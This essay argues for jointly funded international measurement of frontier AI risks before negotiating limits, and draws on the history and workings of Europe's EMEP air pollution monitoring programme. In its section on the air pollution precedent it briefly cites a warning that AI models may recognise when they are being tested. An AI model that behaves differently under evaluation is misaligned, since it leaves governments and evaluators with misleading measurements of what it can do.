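# Shared scientific monitoring as the foundation for an international AI risk regime

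## What does it mean to measure first and commit later?

"Measure first, commit later" is a proposal for how governments could agree on international rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several states, including states that do not trust one another, would fund a joint scientific body to measure, by common methods, what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. The body would have no power to impose limits. States would negotiate those afterwards, drawing on its results. The best-known model for this approach is Europe's programme for monitoring air pollution, which both Cold War blocs joined in 1977.

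The proposal responds to a disagreement that was evident in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A day later, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the UN Security Council that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set of global standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global governance structure. Roytburg also reports Pakistan's concern that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

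Suppose that one of these governments proposed a ceiling on the computing power used to train any AI model. A government that expects catastrophe would want a low ceiling. One that thinks the fears are overblown would see a low ceiling as an attempt to freeze its industry, and the two have no mutually accepted measurements they could use to agree on a number. Even if they did agree, each would still have to trust that the other was not secretly training a larger model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that without early agreements against secrecy, countries may be unable to trust one another not to run hidden AI projects.

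Governments have limited information about their own companies either way. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN Scientific Panel, which reports (2026) that government experts receive mainly the test data that developers choose to share. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the American system for evaluating models as voluntary, contested and incomplete, and finds that Beijing has no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks. So it is not obvious whose figures Washington and Beijing would exchange, even if they agreed to do so.

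### The five claims

The case for measuring first is a chain of five claims.

1. Common methods give comparable data. Two laboratories that test the same model but allow it different tools, or a different number of attempts, can get different scores for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. An agreed procedure removes that source of confusion.
2. Comparable data give shared facts. Officials can stop arguing about whose numbers to believe. They may go on arguing about what the numbers mean: two governments can accept that a model answers most of a set of virology questions correctly and still disagree about whether it would help anyone make a weapon.
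3. Working together builds trust among experts and officials.
4. Shared facts make targets negotiable.
5. The same data later help to review compliance.

Not everyone who favours joint measurement accepts the claim about trust. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the air pollution treaty, credits the treaty's exchanges between scientists and policymakers with "mutual trust and learning". *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on how states might coordinate the spraying of sunlight-reflecting particles into the upper atmosphere, draws a different lesson from nuclear arms control. It argues that the Cold War rivals did not need to start by trusting each other, because each side could independently measure what mattered, such as warhead counts and delivery systems. If that is right, a joint AI body could work among officials who still distrust one another, provided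 each of them can check the results.

*From Particles to Policy* argues that, in many cases, a quantity that each side could measure and check turned political disagreements, even between adversaries, into manageable coordination problems. The researchers Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis make a weaker claim, quoted in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), that shared scientific understanding is a "precondition for progress" on climate change and biodiversity. Governments may need agreed facts before they can bargain, but still decline to bargain once they have them.

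Moderate doubts about each claim add up. If each of the five links had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80 per cent is invented, and the calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because the links are not all equally necessary. Shared facts could make a target negotiable even if trust never developed.

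The five claims do not settle the timing. Measurement might help negotiators a great deal, but delaying negotiations until the results are in might still be a mistake. At the launch of the panel's report in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Existing plans put the steps in different orders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a staged plan in which the United States and China first monitor AI developments and share information, and only later negotiate a ban on training above a set threshold. In Amodei's sequence at the Security Council, as Roytburg describes it, countries would instead start with small agreements that all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build the systems to verify them.

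### Monitoring, assessment and verification

Monitoring is the repeated, standardised measurement of a quantity, without judging whether anyone broke a rule. Assessment is an expert review of existing evidence, with no new measurements. Verification is an independent check of whether a party kept a commitment.

Suppose two households share a well. Every morning someone lowers a marked tape and writes the water level in a notebook. This is monitoring, and it needs no rule about water use. After two dry summers, the households ask a hydrologist whether the well will run dry. The hydrologist takes no new measurements, but gives an assessment based on the notebook, rainfall records and published work on local wells. The households then promise to draw no more than 400 litres a day and, for verification, ask a neighbour to read the meters on both pumps.

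A falling water level in the notebook means that somebody drew too much or that it has not rained, and the households cannot tell from it who was at fault. Di Primio (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in the European Air Pollution Regime*, found a similar gap in the air pollution programme, which collects emission figures from governments and also measures pollutants in air and rain. Di Primio concluded that these data were necessary but not sufficient for verifying compliance, because nobody could be sure the reported emissions were truthful without measuring every source continuously. Real verification, di Primio added, requires a system that belongs to the treaty itself and has the power to install and run its own monitoring. This qualifies the last of the five claims, since data from a joint body may help a compliance review without being enough to decide it.

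Not everyone distinguishes monitoring from verification. Di Primio notes that a 1991 protocol to the air pollution treaty obliges its parties to establish "a mechanism for monitoring compliance". Under the definitions above, that would be verification. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, also pairs monitoring with enforcement. Readers of a proposal for "international AI monitoring" therefore have to check what the proposed body would do.

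The same caution applies to institutions. The UN Scientific Panel does assessment. It documents evidence, agreement and disagreement among scientists, and describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as one of its models, that would also have done assessment. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Such a channel lets one government tell the other that something has gone wrong, but it involves no regular measurement, expert review or check on whether promises are kept.

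### Conventions, protocols and binding commitments

A binding commitment is a duty under international law, such as a limit to be met by a set date. A pledge or statement of principles may carry political weight but does not create such a duty. A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims, creates institutions, and leaves specific duties to later agreements called protocols.

In the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, governments undertake to "endeavour to limit and, as far as possible, gradually reduce and prevent" air pollution. The 1985 protocol on sulphur requires a cut of at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. Both treaties bind the states that joined them. But Byrne (2015), in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, points out that the convention's qualified language makes specific breaches hard to identify, whereas anyone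 with reliable emission figures can work out whether a country met the sulphur target.

Byrne argues that the Air Convention's loose wording made it easier for states to take part, and that the convention may have been effective because it was vague. Precision also has a drawback, since a protocol binds only the states that join it, and several large polluters, including the United Kingdom and Poland, stayed out of the 1985 protocol.

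AI already has a binding treaty in this broad sense. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* points to the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. That treaty is a framework convention and sets no limit on model capabilities. "Commit later" refers to commitments more like those in the sulphur protocol, with limits exact enough that a state could plainly fail to meet them.

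### Four terms from AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Very few organisations make them. According to the UN Scientific Panel, companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, and 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025 came from the private sector. A government-funded joint body would therefore depend on access to systems that private firms own.

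An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or whether safeguards can stop it. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are standardised sets of scored tasks. According to the UN Scientific Panel, the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. A single evaluation is one measurement. It becomes monitoring when somebody runs it in the same way on model after model and keeps a record of the results.

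Compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models, is the most physical thing about AI. Chips take up space and draw electricity, so outsiders can at least try to count compute. The UN Scientific Panel puts 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent in the rest of the world, as of 2025. These figures leave out any cluster that a government has managed to hide.

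A dual-use technology has both civilian and military or harmful uses. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the attackers who exploit them. This is awkward for a measurement body, because a government or company may want to keep detailed results about such a skill secret.

### Why air pollution, and why not

Air pollution is the usual precedent for measuring first because rival blocs monitored it jointly before there were any limits, and binding limits followed. Rothschild (2016) calls the monitoring programme the first concrete collaboration between the communist and capitalist blocs after the Helsinki Accords of 1975, the East–West agreement on security and cooperation in Europe. World Resources Institute's *The Most Successful Air Pollution Treaty You've Never Heard Of* praises the Air Convention for bringing scientists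 and policymakers together. Historians and lawyers have doubts about this precedent. Rothschild also finds that fears about national security and about sharing data with the enemy shaped the programme, and Byrne cites the view that countries met the 30 per cent target mainly through industrial decline and energy policies unrelated to the protocol. Air pollution may also be a poor guide to AI, because AI models may recognise when they are being tested, as the UN Scientific Panel warns, while sulphur dioxide behaves the same whether or not anyone measures it. Many writers on AI governance use nuclear institutions as their model instead, but *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records objections to that comparison too. Among them are that software is diffuse and changes quickly, which makes it harder to monitor than nuclear material, and that governments share no view of AI's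 danger comparable to the response to Hiroshima.

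## How did rival states come to monitor acid rain together?

In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén wrote in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* that Scandinavian rain and lakes were becoming more acid, and blamed rising sulphur dioxide emissions across Europe. He called the article "An Insidious Chemical Warfare Among the Nations of Europe". Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which turns into sulphuric acid in the air and can fall in rain far from the chimney. Odén's longer 1968 report, *Nederbördens och luftens försurning* ("The acidification of precipitation and air"), drew on about 15 years of measurements from a European network of stations.

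That network's Swedish core dated from 1947, when the scientist Hans Egnér wanted to know how far substances falling from the atmosphere fertilised crops, as Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues recount in *Acid rain and air pollution* (2019). No part of the network was built to study pollution. The ecologist Eville Gorham had made the same connection before Odén, working out much of the chemistry in England and Canada between 1955 and 1963, but met what Gorham called a "thundering silence". European scientists had been measuring the chemistry of rain for more than a decade before any government treated the results as a political problem, and that happened only after Odén accused other countries in a newspaper.

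Within weeks, the Swedish government took the matter to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of Western industrial countries. At first, members of its air pollution committee held that sulphur dioxide was a local nuisance that taller chimneys would cure. The Swedish delegate, Göran Persson, was close to losing the argument when he pointed out that scientists had already tracked radioactive fallout from Chinese nuclear tests from one continent to another, so sulphur might travel that far too. The committee agreed to investigate.

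The belief that pollution was local also suited the countries that produced most of it, because taller chimneys were cheap and the damage fell mainly on other people. The acid soils of southern Scandinavia cannot neutralise much more acid, unlike the carbonate-rich soils of the Alps. Dieter Jost, a West German delegate who helped negotiate the later treaty, recalls in *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004) that governments thought it too costly to save Scandinavian fish in Scandinavian lakes.

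### The Western programme of 1972

A planning group of experts met in Paris in 1970 and 1971 to study whether countries could measure the problem together, according to the OECD's *Co-operative technical programme to measure the long range transport of air pollutants* (1972). The Nordic countries did much of the preparation. Their joint research organisation, Nordforsk, chose Brynjulf Ottar, the first director of the Norwegian Institute for Air Research, to lead the scientific work. Ottar had earlier led Norwegian military research on how war gases disperse, according to Hov and Grennfelt's *The legacy of the Nordic contributions to acid rain science and policy*.

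Eleven countries took part in the programme, which began in 1972 and aimed to establish how much sulphur dioxide crossed borders in Western Europe. A measuring station can record how much sulphur arrives, but not where it came from, so the scientists also needed a model. *Organization of long range transport of air pollution monitoring in Europe* (Ottar, 1976) describes the method. The scientists mapped emissions across Europe and used data from the European weather forecasting system to calculate where the wind would carry the sulphur and how much would fall. They compared these calculations with measurements from about 70 ground stations and from aircraft. They could then tabulate how much of each country's sulphur came from each of the other countries. They called these tables "blame matrices", which diplomats later softened to "source-receptor matrices".

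Before the results came in, Sweden prepared its own study for the 1972 UN environment conference in Stockholm. The study included a first estimate of how much of the sulphur falling on Sweden came from abroad. It predicted that half of Sweden's lakes and rivers would reach a critical level of acidity within 50 years if emissions kept rising as they had been.

Ottar's early results indicated that large amounts of sulphuric acid could travel up to a few thousand kilometres. The OECD's final report in 1977 concluded that "sulphur compounds do travel long distances in the atmosphere", and that emissions from elsewhere in Europe measurably affected the air in every European country. At a 2017 reunion of scientists and officials, recorded in Grennfelt's *Acid Rain* (2018), Arne Tollan said the programme had ended the controversy over whether pollution crossed borders, although argument continued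 over how much crossed.

The programme also had no partners in the Soviet bloc to supply emissions figures or run stations, because the OECD had no members there. According to Grennfelt, the results showed that Western Europe received significant amounts of pollution from the East, but the scientists could only estimate those emissions from outside. A treaty also needed Eastern members, and Jan Thompson, who took part in the Norwegian talks in Moscow, told the reunion that no other Eastern country would have joined without the Soviet Union.

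### Norway goes to the East

Experts from both blocs met in Oslo from 3 to 5 December 1974 to discuss the first plans for a permanent monitoring system, more than six months before the Helsinki Accords and before the Western programme had finished. The planners chose the UNECE as host because it was one of very few bodies in which East and West took part as equals.

Rothschild's archival research points to a group of Norwegian scientists and environmental officials, who were working on acid rain in the early to mid-1970s, as the source of the idea for this cooperation, according to the New York University release *Environmental cooperation in 1970s helped ease Cold War tensions* (2016). Some historians have instead credited the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. In Rothschild's account, Norway used technical cooperation to win Eastern support for UN negotiations, then used that support to bring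 the Western polluters into the talks.

Valentin Sokolovsky, who negotiated for the Soviet Union, gives a different account in Sliggers and Kakebeeke's collection. In 1976 Moscow proposed a series of high-level European conferences to carry out the Helsinki Accords, including one on the environment. Several Western governments dismissed this as propaganda, citing Soviet violations of human rights. Soviet experts then searched the documents of the Stockholm and Helsinki conferences for a subject that the West would find harder to refuse, and chose acid rain. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because by Sokolovsky's own chronology the Soviet search began after the Oslo meeting had discussed a monitoring system. Norway can therefore be credited with the monitoring, and Moscow with pushing for a high-level conference where governments would sign an agreement.

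The Soviet Union stood to gain mainly from that conference, which would be a visible product of détente, the easing of tension between the blocs, and would not touch on arms or human rights. It also had an environmental interest. A Soviet institute calculated that the European part of the country received several times more acid deposition across its borders than it sent west, and estimated the yearly damage to farming at more than $150 million. Lars Björkbom, a Swedish diplomat who took part in the negotiations, doubts that such concerns counted for much. He thinks the blocs cooperated because both wanted a channel of communication and the environment posed little danger to the balance between them.

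### Monitoring starts in 1977

The UNECE's environmental advisers set up a task force under Leslie Reed, which met in May and November 1976 to design the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP). EMEP's Steering Body first met on 31 August 1977. Its officers came from both East and West, with a Dutch chairman and vice-chairmen from Hungary, Sweden, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. Norway got a chemistry centre and a modelling centre for the West, and Moscow got a modelling centre for the East. Hov and Grennfelt attribute this division to the need for balance.

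The UN Environment Programme covered part of the costs of the Western centres, the Moscow centre had separate funding, and each country paid for its own measurements. No treaty obliged anyone to pay, and the first phase was to last only from 1978 to 1980.

The hardest problem was Soviet secrecy. To calculate where sulphur would land, the modellers needed to know how much was emitted in each square of a map grid. The Soviet Union would report a national total, but gridded figures would have disclosed where its industry and power stations were. The Soviet government also resisted having monitoring stations on its territory. Sokolovsky suspects that the United States had similar reservations, and notes that it never committed to supplying gridded emissions to EMEP.

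At another meeting in Oslo, in November 1978, the experts worked out a way around this. The Moscow centre would model the movement of pollution inside the Soviet Union, using data it did not share. It would then tell the Western centre how much sulphur from Soviet sources and from other countries crossed each 150-kilometre stretch of the border, at intervals of six hours or less. The Western centre would supply similar figures for pollution moving east. Experts from the Soviet Union, Norway and the United States concluded that the two centres' results were comparable.

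Western scientists thus got the output of a Soviet calculation without its inputs. They could check it against their own models and against measurements from stations outside the Soviet Union, but they could not trace a suspicious figure to a particular region or plant. This was a loss for science, but the Soviet Union would take part only on these terms. Until 1991 the Moscow centre also did these calculations for the Soviet Union's allies.

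### A convention without numbers

Gro Harlem Brundtland, Norway's environment minister, visited the Soviet Union in early 1978 and called for a convention to reduce sulphur dioxide emissions. The two governments agreed that Norway would bring in the other Nordic countries and the Soviet Union its allies. Norway would also put the proposal forward, because the members of the European Economic Community, forerunner of the European Union, disliked anything from Moscow. The historical chapter *Combatting "Acid Rain"* calls the partnership an "unexpected alliance".

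France, West Germany and the United Kingdom led the opposition. British delegates questioned whether acid rain crossed borders, and the Norwegians and Swedes replied with figures showing that several times more sulphur dioxide fell on their countries than they emitted. The French and West Germans argued that too few countries had a stake in the problem. According to Sokolovsky, EMEP's preliminary results at the end of 1978 "put the United Kingdom's delegation in a corner".

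If that is accurate, it is the best evidence that joint monitoring helped to produce the convention. But the OECD had published much the same conclusion the year before, from a purely Western programme. Sokolovsky also lists other pressures, including Denmark's decision to side with its Nordic neighbours and the Stockholm conference's principle that states must not damage the environment of others. Sokolovsky is also not fully reliable on dates. The same passage describes the Green party attacking the West German government in parliament over dying forests during these negotiations, whereas Jost dates the forest alarm to 1982 and says that the Greens had no party at federal level even then. EMEP's early data probably made an already weak British position harder to defend, but they are unlikely to have decided the matter alone.

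Governments on both sides of the Iron Curtain opposed targets for cutting emissions. The Nordic countries proposed concrete reductions, with some Soviet support. Most Western governments refused, partly because they did not believe the East would keep its promises, according to the Dutch official Willem Kakebeeke. East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia also argued against firm commitments because they did not know whether they could cut their emissions. The United States and Canada mostly stayed out of the dispute. Björkbom concludes that a large majority on both sides made sure the treaty would demand little.

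Thirty-four governments and the European Economic Community signed the Air Convention in Geneva on 13 November 1979. It set no reduction figures or timetable, and the participants disagree about whether the plan was to add them later. Sokolovsky remembers an understanding that separate protocols would fix the details. Kakebeeke says that the drafters left out an article on future protocols because several Western countries did not want one, and Björkbom says that the majority defeated a Norwegian and Swedish attempt to include it. Two of the three accounts therefore suggest that adding commitments later was a Nordic hope in 1979, not an agreed plan.

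The convention made EMEP a permanent part of its structure. The Soviet Union got the conference it wanted, though with ministers rather than heads of government, and in May 1980 it became the first state to ratify the convention.

British scientists and officials kept disputing the damage even after there was evidence that sulphur crossed the North Sea. Lars Walløe, one of the Norwegian researchers who presented evidence of fish deaths at the Royal Society in 1980, told the 2017 reunion that a senior member had replied that every important result by a non-British scientist "must be confirmed". A British, Swedish and Norwegian programme re-examined the findings from 1984 to 1990, with money from the British coal and electricity industries, and left the main conclusions unchanged.

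### The first protocol was about money

When the Air Convention came into force in March 1983, its monitoring programme, EMEP, still lacked secure funding. Negotiators had to agree on how some 30 countries would share the cost. Countries that received more pollution than they emitted wanted credit for it, and some asked for special treatment because they were small or far from the centre of Europe. After about 30 attempts, negotiators agreed on a formula that allowed Eastern countries to contribute in kind. Governments signed the funding protocol in September 1984, which made paying for monitoring their first specific duty under the convention. They adopted the first protocol to cut sulphur ten months later.

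### Which came first, trust or monitoring?

The Norwegian scientists first approached the East during détente, and Kakebeeke judges that the environment was the only subject on which the blocs could agree. The Helsinki Accords gave both governments a reason to approve what the experts had begun to plan, but they cannot have started the cooperation, because the Oslo meeting came first. Moscow would probably not have agreed to host an international monitoring centre in a worse political climate.

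Rothschild also argues that monitoring in turn furthered détente and opened the way to political relationships at the UN. The evidence for this is better in environmental diplomacy, where Norway and the Soviet Union built a working alliance on acid rain, than in relations between the superpowers. By Björkbom's account, détente was giving way to confrontation even as the Helsinki Accords were supposed to be taking effect, and by the time of the financing protocol the talks on intermediate-range missiles had broken down. EMEP did not prevent any of this, but it survived, which suggests that a joint programme needs a political opening to start more than it needs good relations to continue.

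There is little sign of strong trust in these years. EMEP's chemists struggled to get permission to visit stations in some Eastern countries. Staff at the UN offices in Geneva thought the secret services had bugged their rooms, so they held sensitive conversations in corridors and on staircases. The same suspicion led to the border calculations, which let Soviet scientists contribute without revealing where the power stations were. A narrower confidence did grow among specialists who met year after year, and the claim that joint measurement builds trust holds much better for them than for their governments.

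Governments accepted air pollution as a subject for joint monitoring because little of military value seemed to depend on it. The exception was the location of Soviet industry, which they had to leave out.

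## How does the air monitoring programme work, and who pays for it?

EMEP adopted and extended the method of the 1972 Western programme. It combines emission figures from governments, measurements of air and rain, and a computer model of where the pollution should have landed.

The governments that have joined the Air Convention meet at least once a year as its Executive Body, which approves EMEP's work plan and budget. A Steering Body manages the programme, and international centres do the central scientific work. The number of centres had grown from the original three to five by 2009 (UNECE, 2009).

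### Governments estimate their own emissions

Each government compiles a national emission inventory, which lists estimated emissions by type of source. Very few of these estimates come from instruments in chimneys. Officials usually multiply the amount of some activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by an emission factor, such as kilograms of sulphur dioxide per tonne of coal. If a country burns 10 million tonnes of coal a year and its officials assume 20 kilograms of sulphur dioxide per tonne, they report 200,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide. If the coal contains more sulphur than they assumed, the reported figure is too low, even though they reported it honestly.

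In the programme's early years, each country estimated its emissions in its own way. Some applied average emission factors to national energy statistics, while others added up estimates for individual plants and types of vehicle. In 1991 EMEP set up a task force on inventories, which worked with a European Community project that had already divided emissions into about 260 activities in 11 groups. Countries could keep their own emission factors, but they now counted the same activities under the same headings.

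Reporting was still patchy. Di Primio checked the record for 1980 to 1993 and found that only 10 of the 20 European parties to the 1985 sulphur protocol had reported a figure for every year. Most of the gaps were for years before 1985, when there was no protocol. Governments also later revised most of the 1980 figures they had supplied in 1985, with the largest changes in Eastern Europe. Even the better figures were uncertain by at least 10 per cent either way.

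A transport model needs complete emissions data, so the modellers filled gaps by interpolation or with their own estimates. EMEP's emissions centre, CEIP, still checks national data and fills the gaps, and it publishes a description of its methods (CEIP, 2024). Governments currently report under UNECE's *Guidelines for Reporting Emissions and Projections Data* (2023), which apply from 2024.

### National laboratories measure air and rain

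The first measuring phase, from 1978 to 1980, had 46 stations in 14 countries. By 1985 there were 87 stations in 24 countries, and by the mid-1990s there were about 100. National laboratories run them. A good site is well away from towns and large chimneys, because its measurements have to represent the average air across a large square on the map. Staff collect 24-hour samples and measure the substances in them.

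EMEP first monitored sulphur compounds. It added nitrogen compounds and ozone in the 1980s, then trace metals and persistent organic pollutants (toxic chemicals that break down very slowly) in the 1990s. Many laboratories did not keep up. At the end of 1993, fewer than 30 stations were running the full programme, and coverage was thin in Eastern and Southern Europe.

EMEP could not give every laboratory the same instruments, so laboratories started with the equipment they already had and often kept it. The chemical centre at the Norwegian Institute for Air Research therefore had to find out how comparable their results were. It issued a manual of recommended methods in 1977, and by 1990 most laboratories used those methods or other well-established ones. Methods still differ, and EMEP's *Overview of sampling and analytical methods 2023* (2025) lists them station by station.

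Every year the centre sends the laboratories synthetic and real samples and compares their results. In the tests up to the early 1990s, the average result was always close to the expected value. Individual results mostly varied by 5 to 10 per cent around it, after the centre excluded one or two outliers. Six laboratories produced more than 70 per cent of the outliers in two successive rounds, so the centre knew which laboratories had problems.

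This test checks only the chemical analysis, so it cannot detect sampling errors, such as a faulty pump drawing the wrong amount of air through the filter. To look for such errors, EMEP ran several samplers side by side at Langenbrügge in West Germany in 1985 and 1986. Their results differed systematically by up to 20 per cent, but different laboratories had analysed the samples, so the scientists could not tell how much of the difference came from the samplers.

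Rain measurements are easier to check because dissolved salts and acids split into positively and negatively charged particles, and the charges in any sample must balance. If the measured charges do not add up to roughly zero, the laboratory has missed a substance or measured one badly. The centre also compares new results with a station's earlier ones, marks doubtful data, and visits sites. Its experts visited 25 stations and judged that four might be picking up nearby pollution or stood too high.

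The centre could query a result, ask for a new analysis or leave the data out, but these checks gave it no power over the laboratories. In one early comparison with the model, the scientists used the shared tests to work out a correction factor for each laboratory, then multiplied some sulphate results by these factors. This let them use data that would otherwise have been misleading, without any government having to replace its equipment first.

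### The models trace pollution back to countries

The modelling centre at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute in Oslo divided Europe into squares 150 kilometres on a side. Four times a day, its model traced the path that air arriving in each square had taken over the previous 96 hours. It then followed the air along that path, adding emissions from each square on the way and calculating chemical changes and the loss of pollutants to rain and to the ground. The amount of a pollutant left in the air on arrival gave its concentration, and the amount that fell gave the deposition.

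The Moscow centre's model tracked plumes outwards from their sources. The two models gave slightly different estimates of Europe's sulphur, and EMEP accepted both as reasonable. Both models depended on emissions data, which the Soviet Union supplied only in the restricted form agreed in 1978.

Since the Oslo model keeps the pollution from each country separate, its output can fill a source-receptor matrix. For deposition at one place *j*, the formula is

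$$D_j = \sum_i T_{ij}E_i$$

Here *E*ᵢ is the emissions of country *i*, and *T*ᵢⱼ is a transfer coefficient, the fraction of those emissions that lands at *j*. The total deposition at *j* is the sum of each country's emissions multiplied by its coefficient. The real tables also include shipping and natural sources.

Take two invented countries, A and B, which each emit 100 units of sulphur in a year. A lake district in a third country receives 0.3 of A's emissions and 0.1 of B's:

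$$D = (0.3 \times 100) + (0.1 \times 100) = 40$$

So 40 units land in the lake district, 30 from A and 10 from B. A measuring station by the lake would detect only the total. With the matrix, the third country can also calculate how much a cut in emissions would reduce deposition. If A cut 20 units, deposition would fall by 6. B would have to cut 60 units for the same result, although the two countries emit equal amounts.

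The sum works only if effects add up, so that doubling A's emissions doubles what lands from A. Di Primio explains that the Oslo model's equations had this property. Real atmospheric chemistry does not always have it, and ozone, which forms when other pollutants react in sunlight, is a well-known exception. In its report for 2011, EMEP filled the tables using "perturbation runs", in which the modellers change one country's emissions, run the model again and attribute the difference to that country.

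The coefficients also change with the weather. More British sulphur reaches Norway in a year of steady westerly winds than in a calm one. The modellers therefore used each year's actual weather. Year-to-year changes in weather could alter pollution levels at least as much as the emission cuts governments reported.

### How well did the models match the measurements?

An early test of the model covered October 1978 to September 1980. At 40 stations, measured sulphur dioxide averaged 4.77 micrograms of sulphur per cubic metre, and the model's average was 4.73. The correlation across the stations was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match. For sulphate in rain it was 0.70. Errors at individual stations cancel out in the averages, but the results were good enough to show that the model had the general pattern right.

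Nitrogen was harder to match, and a comparison for 1989 found that measured nitrogen dioxide was 1.7 times what the model calculated. When the two disagree, scientists have to work out whether the emission figures, the instruments or the model is at fault. They can compare several years, or hold the weather constant in the model and see whether the mismatch remains.

Long records also showed that sulphur dioxide fell or had no clear trend between 1979 and 1988 at every station with enough data to test. It fell by 20 to 40 per cent in Britain and France, and by 10 to 40 per cent in southern Scandinavia. Rain in much of Central Europe was more acid than pH 4.1 on average from 1978 to 1982, but the map of averages for the next five years showed no such area. The reductions occurred where the model would have predicted them from the emission cuts that governments had reported.

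In a more recent comparison, EMEP (2022) found that fine-particle pollution in 2020 increased from northern to southern Europe in both the model results and the station measurements. The centres report such results to the Steering Body and the Executive Body. The secretariat used to combine them with national reports in a short review for the governments' annual meeting, and in a longer review every fourth year.

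### What the 1984 protocol pays for

The UN Environment Programme was due to stop paying for EMEP at the end of 1984. Even with that contribution, funding had been "inadequate to support fully the EMEP work plan", according to the funding agreement, UNECE's *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1984).

The protocol covers the annual costs of the international centres. Every party inside the area that EMEP monitors must contribute. Others, such as the United States and Canada, may contribute voluntarily, as may organisations and individuals if the Executive Body agrees. Extra contributions can reduce everyone's bill or fund specific work. Contributors may pay in kind or in non-convertible currency, which mattered to Eastern governments short of hard currency.

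An annex sets the shares. The version that applied from 1995 included the following, shown with the amount owed for each on a round budget of $2 million.

| Contributor | Share of mandatory contributions | Bill on a $2 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 20.78% | $415,600 |
| Germany | 18.47% | $369,400 |
| France | 11.99% | $239,800 |
| United Kingdom | 8.61% | $172,200 |
| Sweden | 2.66% | $53,200 |
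| Ukraine | 2.60% | $52,000 |
| Norway | 1.13% | $22,600 |
| Holy See | 0.02% | $400 |

Norway had done more than any other country to start the programme but owed very little of the compulsory money. The Executive Body later tied the shares to the scale the UN uses to divide its own costs, which broadly follows national income. For 2009, UNECE (2008) calculated each country's contribution from the UN's 2007 scale. Using the UN scale spared the parties from bargaining over every budget, though any change to the annex still needs consensus.

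The programme's shared budget is small. The Executive Body raised it to $2,142,520 a year for 2004 to 2006, according to UNECE (2006). European air monitoring costs much more in total, because each country also pays for its own stations and laboratories. The centres relied on other sources of funding too. In 2007 the Oslo modelling centre received a further $428,142 from its host institute and from projects funded by the Nordic Council of Ministers and the European Community, according to UNECE (2008). Belarus matched its cash payment for that year with work for the task force on inventories.

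This division of costs made the central programme cheap, but it made the network's quality depend on national budgets. Di Primio attributes the missing stations and incomplete measurements to how much governments were willing to invest. Some work is still short of money. Ruyssenaars (2026), EMEP's chair, warned in *updates from the Convention* that the budget would not cover all the chapters of the inventory guidebook that need revision, even with help from the European Commission.

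Monitoring needs steady money more than most research does. A laboratory can postpone an experiment for a year, but rain that was not sampled last year cannot be sampled now. A few missing years can make it impossible to tell a real fall in pollution from a run of favourable weather. The protocol therefore has the Executive Body adopt each budget at least a year in advance. The protocol did not enter into force until January 1988, because it first had to be ratified by at least 19 states and organisations inside the monitoring area that together accounted for more than 40 per cent of the UN's assessment scale.

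### Why the data could not verify compliance

In 1996, Di Primio found EMEP's data good enough to show trends and guide policy. Governments accepted the matrices from EMEP's model as a measure of how much air pollution each country sent to the others, and used them when they discussed emission cuts.

The programme could not reliably verify reported emissions, as the lake district example shows. Suppose that B reports 100 units but emits 150. The model, using the reported figures, gives a deposition of 40 units, but 45 actually land. A gap of 5 units is easy to miss when samplers can disagree by 20 per cent. Even a perfect measurement would not identify B as the source, because A might have emitted about 17 units more than it reported, or the transfer coefficients might be slightly wrong. More stations in more places would narrow the possibilities but would not settle the question.

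The institutions were a further obstacle. The stations belonged to the governments whose emissions were in question, and the centres, despite their international standing, were national institutes. According to Di Primio, a real verification agency would have to obtain the raw statistics behind each inventory, recalculate the results, measure emissions at large plants and inspect sites. Nobody had ever used EMEP in this way, and doing so would require states to give up some control over their territory, as they do for nuclear inspectors.

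The Executive Body did not press governments either. In its yearly review, it seems only to have read the secretariat's reports and let countries correct their entries, without analysing compliance. No government had ever used the convention's procedure for settling disputes. The inventory task force wrote a guidebook chapter on "verification", but by this it meant checks to help compilers improve their own figures, and it disclaimed any intention of policing a protocol.

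Some of the reported figures looked odd; a few countries had given the same round number for years. Di Primio saw no serious reason to suspect deceit, and EMEP's experts blamed weak infrastructure in most cases. That is plausible, but the data alone could not show whether a government was being dishonest or just had poor statistics.

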